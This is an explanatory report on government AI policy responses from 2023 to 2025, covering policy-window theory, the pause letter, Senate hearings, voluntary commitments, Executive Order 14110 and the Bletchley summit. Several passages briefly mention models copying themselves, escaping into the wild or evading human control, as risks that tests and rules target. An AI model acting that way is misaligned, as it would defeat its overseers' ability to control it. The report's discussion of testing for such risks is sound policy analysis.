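# How Governments Reacted to AI Surprises, 2023 to 2025

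## What a policy window is and how to judge what passes through it

Between 2023 and 2025, governments in North America, Europe and Asia produced a large body of policy on artificial intelligence, much of it in bursts. The first burst followed two releases by the American company OpenAI: the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. By early February 2023, ChatGPT had more than 100 million users. Before the end of that year, the US president had signed an executive order on AI, Britain had hosted an international summit on the technology's dangers, and both countries had announced government institutes to test advanced models. The second, shorter burst began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model named R1 and politicians in Washington began arguing over American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China.

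Two advances between those dates drew no comparable reaction. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. In December it announced a stronger successor, o3. Specialists thought both were large advances. Governments said little about o1 but reacted strongly to R1, a later reasoning model with similar abilities.

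Political scientists have studied this sort of unevenness for forty years, mostly in fields such as health, transport and disaster relief. Some of their work explains when policy changes, and more recent work deals with whether the change is proportionate to the problem.

### Problems, solutions and politics

The standard account of policy timing comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who based it on interviews with people working on health and transport policy and published it in 1984. As *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes it, Kingdon treated a government noticing a problem, officials drawing up the options and a politician picking the best one as three separate processes, or "streams", that can happen in any order. He rejected the textbook view that they happen in sequence.

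In the problem stream, many issues compete for attention. Policymakers can attend seriously to very few of them, and the choice depends only loosely on how much each one matters. Attention shifts quickly when a statistic changes, a report comes in on a failing programme, or something dramatic happens, and it can shift away just as quickly.

Solutions take much longer to develop. In the policy stream, researchers, officials, legislative staff and lobbyists share and revise ideas, often for years, until they look workable, affordable and tolerable to voters and elected politicians. Kingdon called this "softening". Many of the ideas began as answers to other problems. Cohen, March and Olsen, whose 1972 model of organisations Kingdon drew on, wrote of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

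The politics stream is whatever makes people in office willing to act: the public mood as they perceive it, pressure from interest groups, or a change of government.

A policy window is the short period when attention, a ready solution and political will coincide, allowing a stalled proposal to pass. Advocates with a favourite proposal, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, wait for a window and then attach their proposal to whatever problem has just come up, but they often fail. *Travelling Far and Wide?*, a study of how the theory works in autocracies, stresses that change may not follow even when all three elements are in place, and Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows close before anyone uses them.

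Attention moves much faster than drafting, so whatever passes through a window was probably mostly written before it opened. A government surprised by a new model in March cannot design a licensing system by June. It can adopt a draft its staff already have, or do things that need little drafting, such as holding hearings and collecting promises from companies. The quiet after o1 and o3 therefore has several possible explanations. Perhaps few people in government noticed the models. They may also have noticed but had no new proposal ready, or had one they did not want to pass.

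A well-known weakness of the theory is that it is too easy to find a window afterwards, by assuming that the streams must have joined because a law passed. To claim that a window *caused* a policy, a researcher needs some idea of what would have happened without the window. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the theory, but judged that only 334 applied it. They also repeat an earlier review's complaint that researchers share Kingdon's vocabulary without sharing definitions.

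### A focusing event without a disaster

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for the sudden push that puts a problem in front of policymakers. Thomas Birkland later defined the term more precisely in *After Disaster*, drawing on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event is one that is sudden and fairly rare, that does or reveals possible harm to a particular place or community, and that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. The event is only "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much it will change. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. By contrast, school shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but seldom change the law,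 because each side fills the debate with its own version of the problem.

ChatGPT meets some of these conditions very well. It was sudden, and legislators could try it on the same day as the public. It meets only the weaker condition on harm, because it revealed the possibility of harm. The people it might hurt were not concentrated in a particular place or a definable group. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, also describes focusing events as events that the major actors in a field do not control and cannot plan for their own advantage. ChatGPT does not fit that description, because OpenAI was a major actor and chose the launch date.

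Kingdon's original, looser idea suits a product launch better. It covered symbols that suddenly catch on as well as disasters. One of Kingdon's examples was also a machine, the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. Kingdon thought such symbols reinforce a worry people already have and seldom start one. Birkland would drop symbols from the definition because they have no clear time and place. But Birkland also argues that large events become symbols, and that each side gives them the meaning it needs.

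An oil spill leaves a damaged coast, a bill for the damage and usually a rule that failed. ChatGPT's launch left none of these to define the problem, so people could quickly link it to lost jobs, faked news, a race with China or human extinction, and each reading came with different remedies. A *surprise window* is a policy window that a perceived leap in AI opens without any disaster. During one, governments have to decide what the problem is while they are already choosing the solution.

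### Too much and too little

Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has studied *disproportionate policy responses*, in which costs and benefits, or ends and means, are out of balance. In *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis*, he defines an overreaction as a policy that imposes costs without offsetting benefits, and an underreaction as one that yields a smaller net benefit than an alternative would have.

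A policy is an overreaction if its costs exceed its benefits, and an underreaction if some other policy would have a greater net benefit. Taken literally, the definition of underreaction also covers overreactions, since doing nothing has a net benefit of zero, which is better than a net loss, so a further condition is needed to separate the two. In *Proportionate and disproportionate policy responses to climate change*, Maor, Tosun and Jordan (2017) describe underreaction as a slow, insufficient or missing response to a risk or opportunity that has grown. Underreaction is harder to demonstrate than overreaction because the better policy is hypothetical.

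Maor and colleagues also set out when each error is likely. They expect overreaction after focusing events, especially if public attention was already high, because politicians then want to show immediate action. Their example is Germany's decision to close its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident. They expect underreaction where the public pays little attention, as with the mixtures of drug residues in rivers and lakes, which endanger aquatic life but which few voters have asked anyone to regulate. If the same pattern holds for AI, we would expect too much policy after ChatGPT and R1 and too little after o1 and o3. However, these were hypotheses about climate policy, which Maor and colleagues illustrated but did not test.

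A disproportionate response is not always a mistake. Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that leaders who are vulnerable to voters sometimes deliberately overreact to claim credit or underreact to avoid blame, and that such policies sometimes work.

### Four tests

A policy is *calibrated* if its size and design match what its makers could know about the risk at the time. It is *reactive* if its timing or content follows the public mood more than the evidence about risk. Four tests help show which description fits.

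The test of *cause* is whether the policy would have come anyway. In Birkland's view, events can break deadlocks and speed up existing trends, but do not create new policies by themselves. The useful evidence is therefore a dated record of what the draft contained before the event, how fast it was moving, and what changed afterwards. If neither the pace nor the content changed, the surprise does not explain the policy. If the event brought a law forward by two years or added a chapter to it, the surprise caused only the earlier date or the added chapter. Advances that produced no policy, such as o1 and o3, are a useful comparison.

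*Size* refers to whether the policy's burden matched the risk as known at the time. *Incomplete assessments*, which applies Maor's ideas to Covid-19, breaks this down into the intensity, timing and scope of the response, and compares these with the scale of the problem, the available evidence and the wider consequences. Maor and colleagues point out that a response that looks like an overreaction at one time may later look proportionate, or even too weak. Hindsight is therefore a poor guide to whether the decision was sound, just as never having a fire doesn't show that buying fire insurance was an overreaction.

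The phrase "as then known" is hard to apply because much about the risks of AI was not known in 2023. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is indispensable, but argues that governments that wait for too much of it will systematically neglect some risks. It points out that calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. It proposes that regulation should first help governments find and study the risks. On that view, a measure that produces information and imposes little burden can be proportionate to a danger nobody yet understands, while a ban that imposes a heavy burden might not be.

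A policy can also be the right size when adopted and go wrong later, so *fit* needs a separate test of whether the instrument tracks the risk as the technology changes. Maor and colleagues distinguish a policy's objective, its instrument, the instrument's exact setting and the range of people it covers, any of which can be too strict or too lax. One AI instrument is the compute threshold, which applies a rule to a model once its developers have used more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train it. The threshold fits only while more training computation goes with more danger. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the unchanged rule will miss them.

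Finally, *adaptability* is whether a government can revise a policy without the policy collapsing. Some policies adjust automatically, like welfare payments that rise with inflation. Others need a correction and survive it. Within a month of the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, Congress set aside $700 billion for a financial rescue, which Maor classes as a deliberate overreaction. Once the banks were stable, Congress cut the sum to $475 billion. The European Union's market in carbon permits also survived after over-allocation of permits led to a crash in the price, and Maor and colleagues still described it in 2017 as the EU's most important climate instrument. A policy that rests on one president's signature is easy to cancel, which is different from being easy to revise, because the next president can end all of it in a day.

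We can't judge a policy's size, fit or adaptability from the fact that a surprise triggered it. In Kingdon's account, such triggers are normal. An event draws attention to a problem, but the policy's content comes from people who may have worked on it for years, so a policy passed in reaction to an event can still be well calibrated. The *Exxon Valdez* spill strongly influenced when the Oil Pollution Act passed, but that is no argument against the act. A half-finished proposal can also pass through the same window. Nor does taking a long time necessarily make a policy careful, as the history of tobacco regulation shows.

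### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| 31 March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority announces a temporary block on ChatGPT |
| 16 May 2023 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies before a US Senate subcommittee |
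| 30 May 2023 | Hundreds of AI experts and public figures sign the Statement on AI Risk |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| 15 August 2023 | China's interim rules on generative AI take effect |
| 17 October 2023 | The United States tightens its export controls on advanced chips |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI |
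| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 8 December 2023 | EU negotiators reach a political agreement on the AI Act |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and Britain co-host a second AI summit, in Seoul |
| 13 June 2024 | EU institutions sign the AI Act |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1 |
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on frontier-model safety |
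| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 |
| 13 January 2025 | The Biden administration announces a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 27 January 2025 | The chip maker Nvidia loses nearly $600 billion in market value in one day |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris |
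| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute |
| 13 May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will rescind the January chip rule |
| 3 June 2025 | The US Commerce Department renames its AI safety institute CAISI |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
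| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers |
| 19 November 2025 | The European Commission proposes to delay parts of the AI Act |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump says that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to China |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws |

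## What scientists and companies asked for in spring 2023

In the eleven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, AI researchers and company executives made three prominent public appeals. An open letter in March called for a pause in training stronger models. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should license such models. At the end of that month, researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war.

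### The pause letter

The open letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. It is dated 22 March but reached the newspapers on 29 March, after someone shared it too early on social media.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If developers could not arrange one quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research and the use of models already on the market could continue.

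Developers and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Independent auditors would check compliance. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, certification, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The main reason the letter gave was that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or control. It also said the models were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. It warned of dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilisation, and objected to leaving decisions about these risks to "unelected tech leaders". OpenAI had recently written that, at some point,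 it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the institute replied that this point had come.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565. They included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed, as did three researchers at Google's DeepMind laboratory. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

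The number of signatures shows how many people were alarmed, but not how many wanted a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories first heard of it when asked to sign, and some later qualified their support. Pranksters also added false names before the institute tightened its checks.

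Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, argued that the letter dwelt on a science-fiction future and neglected the harms AI was already doing. The institute answered that it was concerned about both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, thought a six-month pause was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt.

Critics also raised practical objections. One was that nobody could say in advance which unbuilt system would be "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute suggested that a compute threshold could settle this. Another was that China would catch up, and the institute replied that six months was too short for that. But it also conceded that the safety and governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". This was a weakness in the proposal, because a pause long enough for that work could also give rivals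 time to catch up.

No laboratory paused. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, and in May that it had no plans to start within six months. So by its own account, the letter's most obvious target was not doing what its signatories wanted stopped. But OpenAI was following its own schedule. It had made no commitment, and nobody outside the company could check its claims.

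Governments did not impose a moratorium either. That spring a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. She could not suppress her laughter, as Krueger (2023) recalled in *Facing AI extinction*. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, did use the letter to press member states to move faster on AI ethics principles they had already adopted, according to the institute.

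### Three proposals in the Senate

On 16 May Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of current AI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified alongside him. The committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) is the official record.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat chairing the hearing, began by playing a short speech written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Several senators said that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and must not repeat the mistake.

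Hawley's remark is good evidence that surprise prompted the hearing, but not all the proposals made there came from surprise. Amy Klobuchar used part of her time to argue for an existing bill that would help news organisations bargain with Google and Facebook. Marsha Blackburn wanted a national privacy law. Peter Welch planned to reintroduce his bill from the year before to create a digital regulator. These senators were attaching old solutions to a new problem, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

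John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman proposed three. First, a new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Second, models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, including tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape into the wild. Third, experts from outside the company and the agency would audit the results.

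Jon Ossoff asked which models should need a licence. Altman said that a compute threshold would be easiest, though it might have to come down as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as help create new biological agents or manipulate people's beliefs. He also told Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licence for later systems, on the way to artificial general intelligence, and not for what models could do in 2023, so GPT-4 might not have needed one.

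Marcus wanted controls on products that were already reaching the public. He modeled them on the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews the safety of medicines before sale. Before a company released a system to 100 million people, outside scientists would have to judge whether its benefits exceeded its harms. A "nimble monitoring agency" would watch the system after release and could recall it. Marcus also asked for public funding of safety research, and suggested that an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, do some of that research.

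Montgomery proposed what IBM called "precision regulation", which meant regulating particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The riskiest uses would get the strictest rules. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine, and test high-risk systems for bias and other effects. When Lindsey Graham asked whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, she said "I don't think so". When Cory Booker questioned her later, she agreed that she could imagine the need for a specialised agency.

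Some senators doubted that licensing would work. Hirono could not imagine a scheme broad enough to cover such a general tool, and pointed out that requiring labels on generated images does not take a licensing agency. Hawley expected the industry to capture any regulator and preferred to let injured people sue. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that the companies would "run circles around" an agency without money and scientific expertise.

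Late in the hearing, Hawley asked all three witnesses about the pause letter. Marcus had signed it, but took it "spiritually, not literally", and wanted instead to hold back mass deployment without a safety case. Altman opposed a fixed period, and asked whether everyone would stop for another six months after the first six. He wanted to base any halt on test results, and expected that they would one day require one. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Blumenthal said that "the world won't wait", and Booker said that nobody was pausing. Marcus agreed with Booker, and explained that he had signed to draw attention to the problems.

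The request for a licensing agency was better received than the request for a pause, but it did not lead to a law. In July 2023, *AI*, an article for the International Bar Association (Roberts, 2023), reported that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was planning a series of forums on AI. A policy specialist interviewed for the article correctly expected that Congress would not pass a comprehensive framework that year.

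Altman did not stick to his own request either. In May 2025 he and other executives returned to the Senate and urged what Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described as a "hands-off approach". By then the subject was how to win the AI race (Fortune, 2025).

### Who was in the room

The May hearing was the first of six that the subcommittee held on "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. The others dealt with principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of company insiders. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses across all six hearings. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped passages of one to six lines into recurring themes.

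Leach concludes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", which seems too strong given her figures. In the text, she counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, while the appendix lists all 21. Eight of those 21 are listed only as industry representatives, three combine industry with academic or research work, and two are former employees, which makes thirteen at the widest count. No witness appeared for a trade union or a consumer group, which is at least as significant. At the first hearing, a member of the union at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge had their views entered into the record only as letters.

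Leach found that industry witnesses and senators shared three ideas. One was that AI would bring enormous benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said that his company's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Another idea was that AI is inevitable. Both Booker and William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, said that the genie was out of the bottle. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies must stay ahead of China and build American values into the technology.

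Leach argues that these ideas came from industry and made strict regulation look futile or unpatriotic. Her account fits how Blumenthal and Booker treated the proposed pause, which they dismissed as impossible without asking what it would take. But the fact that senators and companies shared these ideas does not show who had them first. Leach gives representative examples but no counts, and in the first hearing a senator, Booker, brought up the genie. She also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI development. Yet Altman had proposed an agency that could withdraw a company's licence, and tests that could keep a model off the market. These hearings are not enough evidence that companies steered the whole debate.

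### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree to it than to a longer letter.

The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explained that people found it hard to speak up about the most severe risks. The one-sentence statement was meant to make that easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. A researcher who privately feared extinction could now see that many colleagues did too, and that those colleagues knew this about one another.

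Fortune (2023) reported more than 300 signatories. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed, along with Bengio, Russell and several professors at Chinese universities. Bill Gates, who had declined to support the pause, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) said that Meta's leaders had not signed and that the organisation had verified each name by email or personal contact.

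Governments responded quickly, but only with statements. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Jean-Pierre, who did not laugh this time, said in general terms that the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities, but she did not mention extinction.

Critics were suspicious of the company signatures, because a firm that warns that its product might end humanity is also advertising the product's power. Some commentators thought the companies wanted rules that only large firms could afford to follow, a danger Marcus had raised in the Senate. Gebru objected that the warning came from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies", and others complained that it drew attention away from known harms. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that societies can manage several risks at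 once.

Commercial motives might explain why Altman signed, but they don't explain well why the academics did, since many of them had no company to promote. Meta had similar interests, yet its leaders did not sign. Signing did not commit the companies to slow down, share information or accept an inspection, so their signatures are weak evidence of what regulation they would have tolerated.

### A pause, a licence and a priority

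All three appeals focused more on future models than on GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute and Altman both wanted independent audits and a new regulator, and both suggested using training computation to decide which models the rules should cover. Their positions on stopping development were also closer than they sounded. The institute wanted developers to pause while they wrote safety rules, whereas Altman wanted them to continue until a model failed a test. This difference mattered a great deal in spring 2023 because the tests did not yet exist.

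Montgomery disagreed with both of them and wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than models. Rules on uses don't cover a general-purpose model until someone applies it to something risky. Hirono raised this difficulty at the hearing, noting that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Licensing models avoids the problem, but someone has to decide which models are dangerous before anyone has used them.

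The extinction statement was compatible with all of these positions, so Altman could consistently reject the pause on 16 May and sign the statement two weeks later. Its breadth allowed both rival companies and their critics to sign, but a government that fully agreed with it still had to choose a policy. Only Montgomery could point to a draft law of roughly the kind she wanted, the EU's AI Act, which was already before the European Parliament.

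## What governments adopted between July and November 2023

After the appeals of spring 2023, the United States and Britain adopted most of their measures in two short periods. In July the White House collected safety promises from seven AI companies. In the four days from 30 October to 2 November, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Britain held its summit at Bletchley Park, and both countries announced institutes to test advanced models.

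The measures had very different legal force. Some only recorded what the participants believed or intended. Others gave governments information or set up public bodies to collect it. Very few required private companies to do anything under threat of punishment.

### Promises at the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments on 21 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists eight.

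The most substantial commitment was red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The companies agreed that their own staff and outside experts would test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it could copy itself, a danger Altman had raised in the Senate. The companies also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, to guard unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on the abilities and limits of each major new model.

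Outsiders can check whether a company has published a report much more easily than whether it has kept its promise to "prioritize" research on societal risks. The last of the eight promises, to build advanced AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, described what the companies already hoped to do.

The promises were also narrow in scope. Those about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any already on the market. GPT-4, which had caused much of the alarm, was listed among the existing models and was therefore exempt. The promise to mark AI content did not cover text, so it would not have helped a teacher identify an essay written by ChatGPT.

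The commitments had no legal basis, no penalty and no outside auditor. The administration acknowledged this, calling them "only a first step" towards binding obligations and saying that new laws would have to follow. The companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Eight more companies had joined by the end of September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records.

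### Nine forums and a roadmap

The new laws had to come from Congress, where Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, began his AI Insight Forums on 13 September. He ran them with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators held nine forums by 6 December, on subjects including jobs, elections, copyright, national security and the most extreme risks.

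The guests at the first forum were a broader group than the witnesses at the public hearings. Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg attended, along with union leaders and civil-rights advocates. Schumer told reporters that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, but that agreement was too general to settle what a bill should contain. The forums were closed to the press and public, and Josh Hawley objected to giving the largest technology companies a private audience with senators.

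Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had meanwhile published an outline of a law that included a licensing body, although Hawley had expressed doubts about one in May. The proposal never came to a vote. Schumer's group published its conclusions on 15 May 2024 as a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Its most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development. On regulation, the four senators mostly listed questions for Senate committees to consider.

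Four months later, when the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for AI developers, *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, a note from the law firm Hinckley Allen, still described the executive as acting "in absence of federal legislation". By the end of 2025 Congress had passed no general law on the safety of advanced models. It had passed the Take It Down Act, which criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them. The act addresses a real harm, but a much narrower one than the forums had discussed.

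### Executive Order 14110

Congress was not about to pass a statute, so Biden used powers he already had to issue Executive Order 14110. An executive order directs the executive branch, and it can bind private companies only where Congress has already given the president some authority over them. Most of the order therefore applied to executive branch officials.

*By the Numbers* (2023), an analysis by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 150 requirements in Biden's executive order and more than 50 federal bodies with the main responsibility for at least one. Twenty-three of the requirements dealt with safety testing, critical infrastructure and weapons risks, and 21 dealt with hiring the AI specialists the government would need for the rest of the work. Others covered civil rights, consumer protection, immigration and the government's own use of AI. The order's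 definition of an agency excluded regulators that are independent of the president, such as the Federal Trade Commission, so Biden could only encourage them to help.

Nearly three quarters of the order's requirements had a deadline, usually within a year. Stanford HAI suggested that the deadlines may have been short because agencies were already doing much of the work, or because the White House wanted to finish before a new president could revoke the order. The first explanation would fit Kingdon's account, in which policies that pass quickly through a policy window were mostly ready beforehand.

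#### The reporting duty

One part of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) did apply to private companies. In section 4.2, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", which meant a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by evading human control.

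Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected training from attack, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and what red-team tests had found. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. Until the Commerce Department defined which models were covered, the model reporting rules applied to those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

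The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The act lets the president demand information from companies in order to study whether American industry can support the national defence. Wilful refusal is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Commerce argued in a notice in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military aircraft and surveillance equipment already used AI and would soon want the most powerful models. It said the government therefore had to know whether American companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could steal or misuse them.

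This argument justifies asking questions about safety. It does not give anyone the power to license a model or block its release, and Biden did not claim to have that power. It is also unclear whether the order required companies to test their models. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), another law firm's analysis, read it as requiring red-teaming. But until the government issued guidance on testing, companies had to report only the results of tests that a company "has conducted". Under that wording, a company that had tested less would have had less to report.

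A second reporting scheme was based on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president special powers over foreign transactions in a national emergency. Biden used an existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks to have the Commerce Department draft rules for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The rules would require these companies to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models. Commerce proposed such a rule in January 2024, but companies would not have to comply unless it was finalized.

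The main duty took effect. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The White House listed the duty as done, but Stanford HAI listed it as "in progress", partly because Commerce did not disclose which companies it had surveyed.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed to replace the single survey with quarterly notices. A company would email the department about any large training run it planned for the next six months and then have 30 days to answer detailed questions. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and noted that the training threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about eight weeks of one employee's time at each company if there were 15. Commerce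 had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

#### How much the agencies completed

After a year, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) announced that agencies had finished more than 100 tasks, all on schedule. Outside checks support part of this claim. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm 11 of the 21 tasks due within 90 days that the White House counted as complete, and 49 of 69 due within 180 days. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed 13 requirements on management and hiring and reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that agencies had fully carried out all of them.

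These figures conflict less than they seem to. Stanford HAI counted a task as done only if it found public evidence beyond the White House's announcement, so some tasks it did not count may have been finished. The auditors chose requirements with clear expectations, which are easier to meet and to check. But Stanford HAI last updated its assessments in June 2024, so the evidence for many of the later tasks is mainly the White House's statements.

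Completed tasks also ranged from a job advertisement to a new government-wide policy. The more consequential results included rules for how federal agencies use AI in decisions that affect people's rights or safety, more than 250 newly hired specialists, and computing time and other resources for over 150 research teams. Agencies also agreed on a funding condition that applied to people outside government. From 2025, scientists with federal grants would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

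### The Bletchley summit

Two days after Biden signed the order, about 150 politicians, officials, executives and researchers met at Bletchley Park in Britain. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to a joint declaration. The countries included the United States, Britain, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether someone misused them or they failed to follow human intentions. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not mention extinction, but they took the risks of AI much more seriously than the people who had laughed in the White House press room that spring.

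The signatories promised little compared with the risks they acknowledged. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and to develop policies at home, which could differ according to "national circumstances". The declaration is not a treaty and set no deadlines. It is good evidence that American and Chinese officials could accept the same description of the danger, but weak evidence that either government would restrict its own companies.

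A smaller group, without China, discussed testing on 2 November. It consisted of ten countries, the EU and most of the leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

The British government published two accounts of what participants had agreed about testing AI models, both on the same day. *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says they agreed that governments would lead tests of upcoming models before their release. The session's own statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), describes a weaker commitment. It says governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in their ability to test models, and will plan to share results where they safely can. The statement gave governments no right to obtain a model, and nobody agreed to delay a release because of a bad test result.

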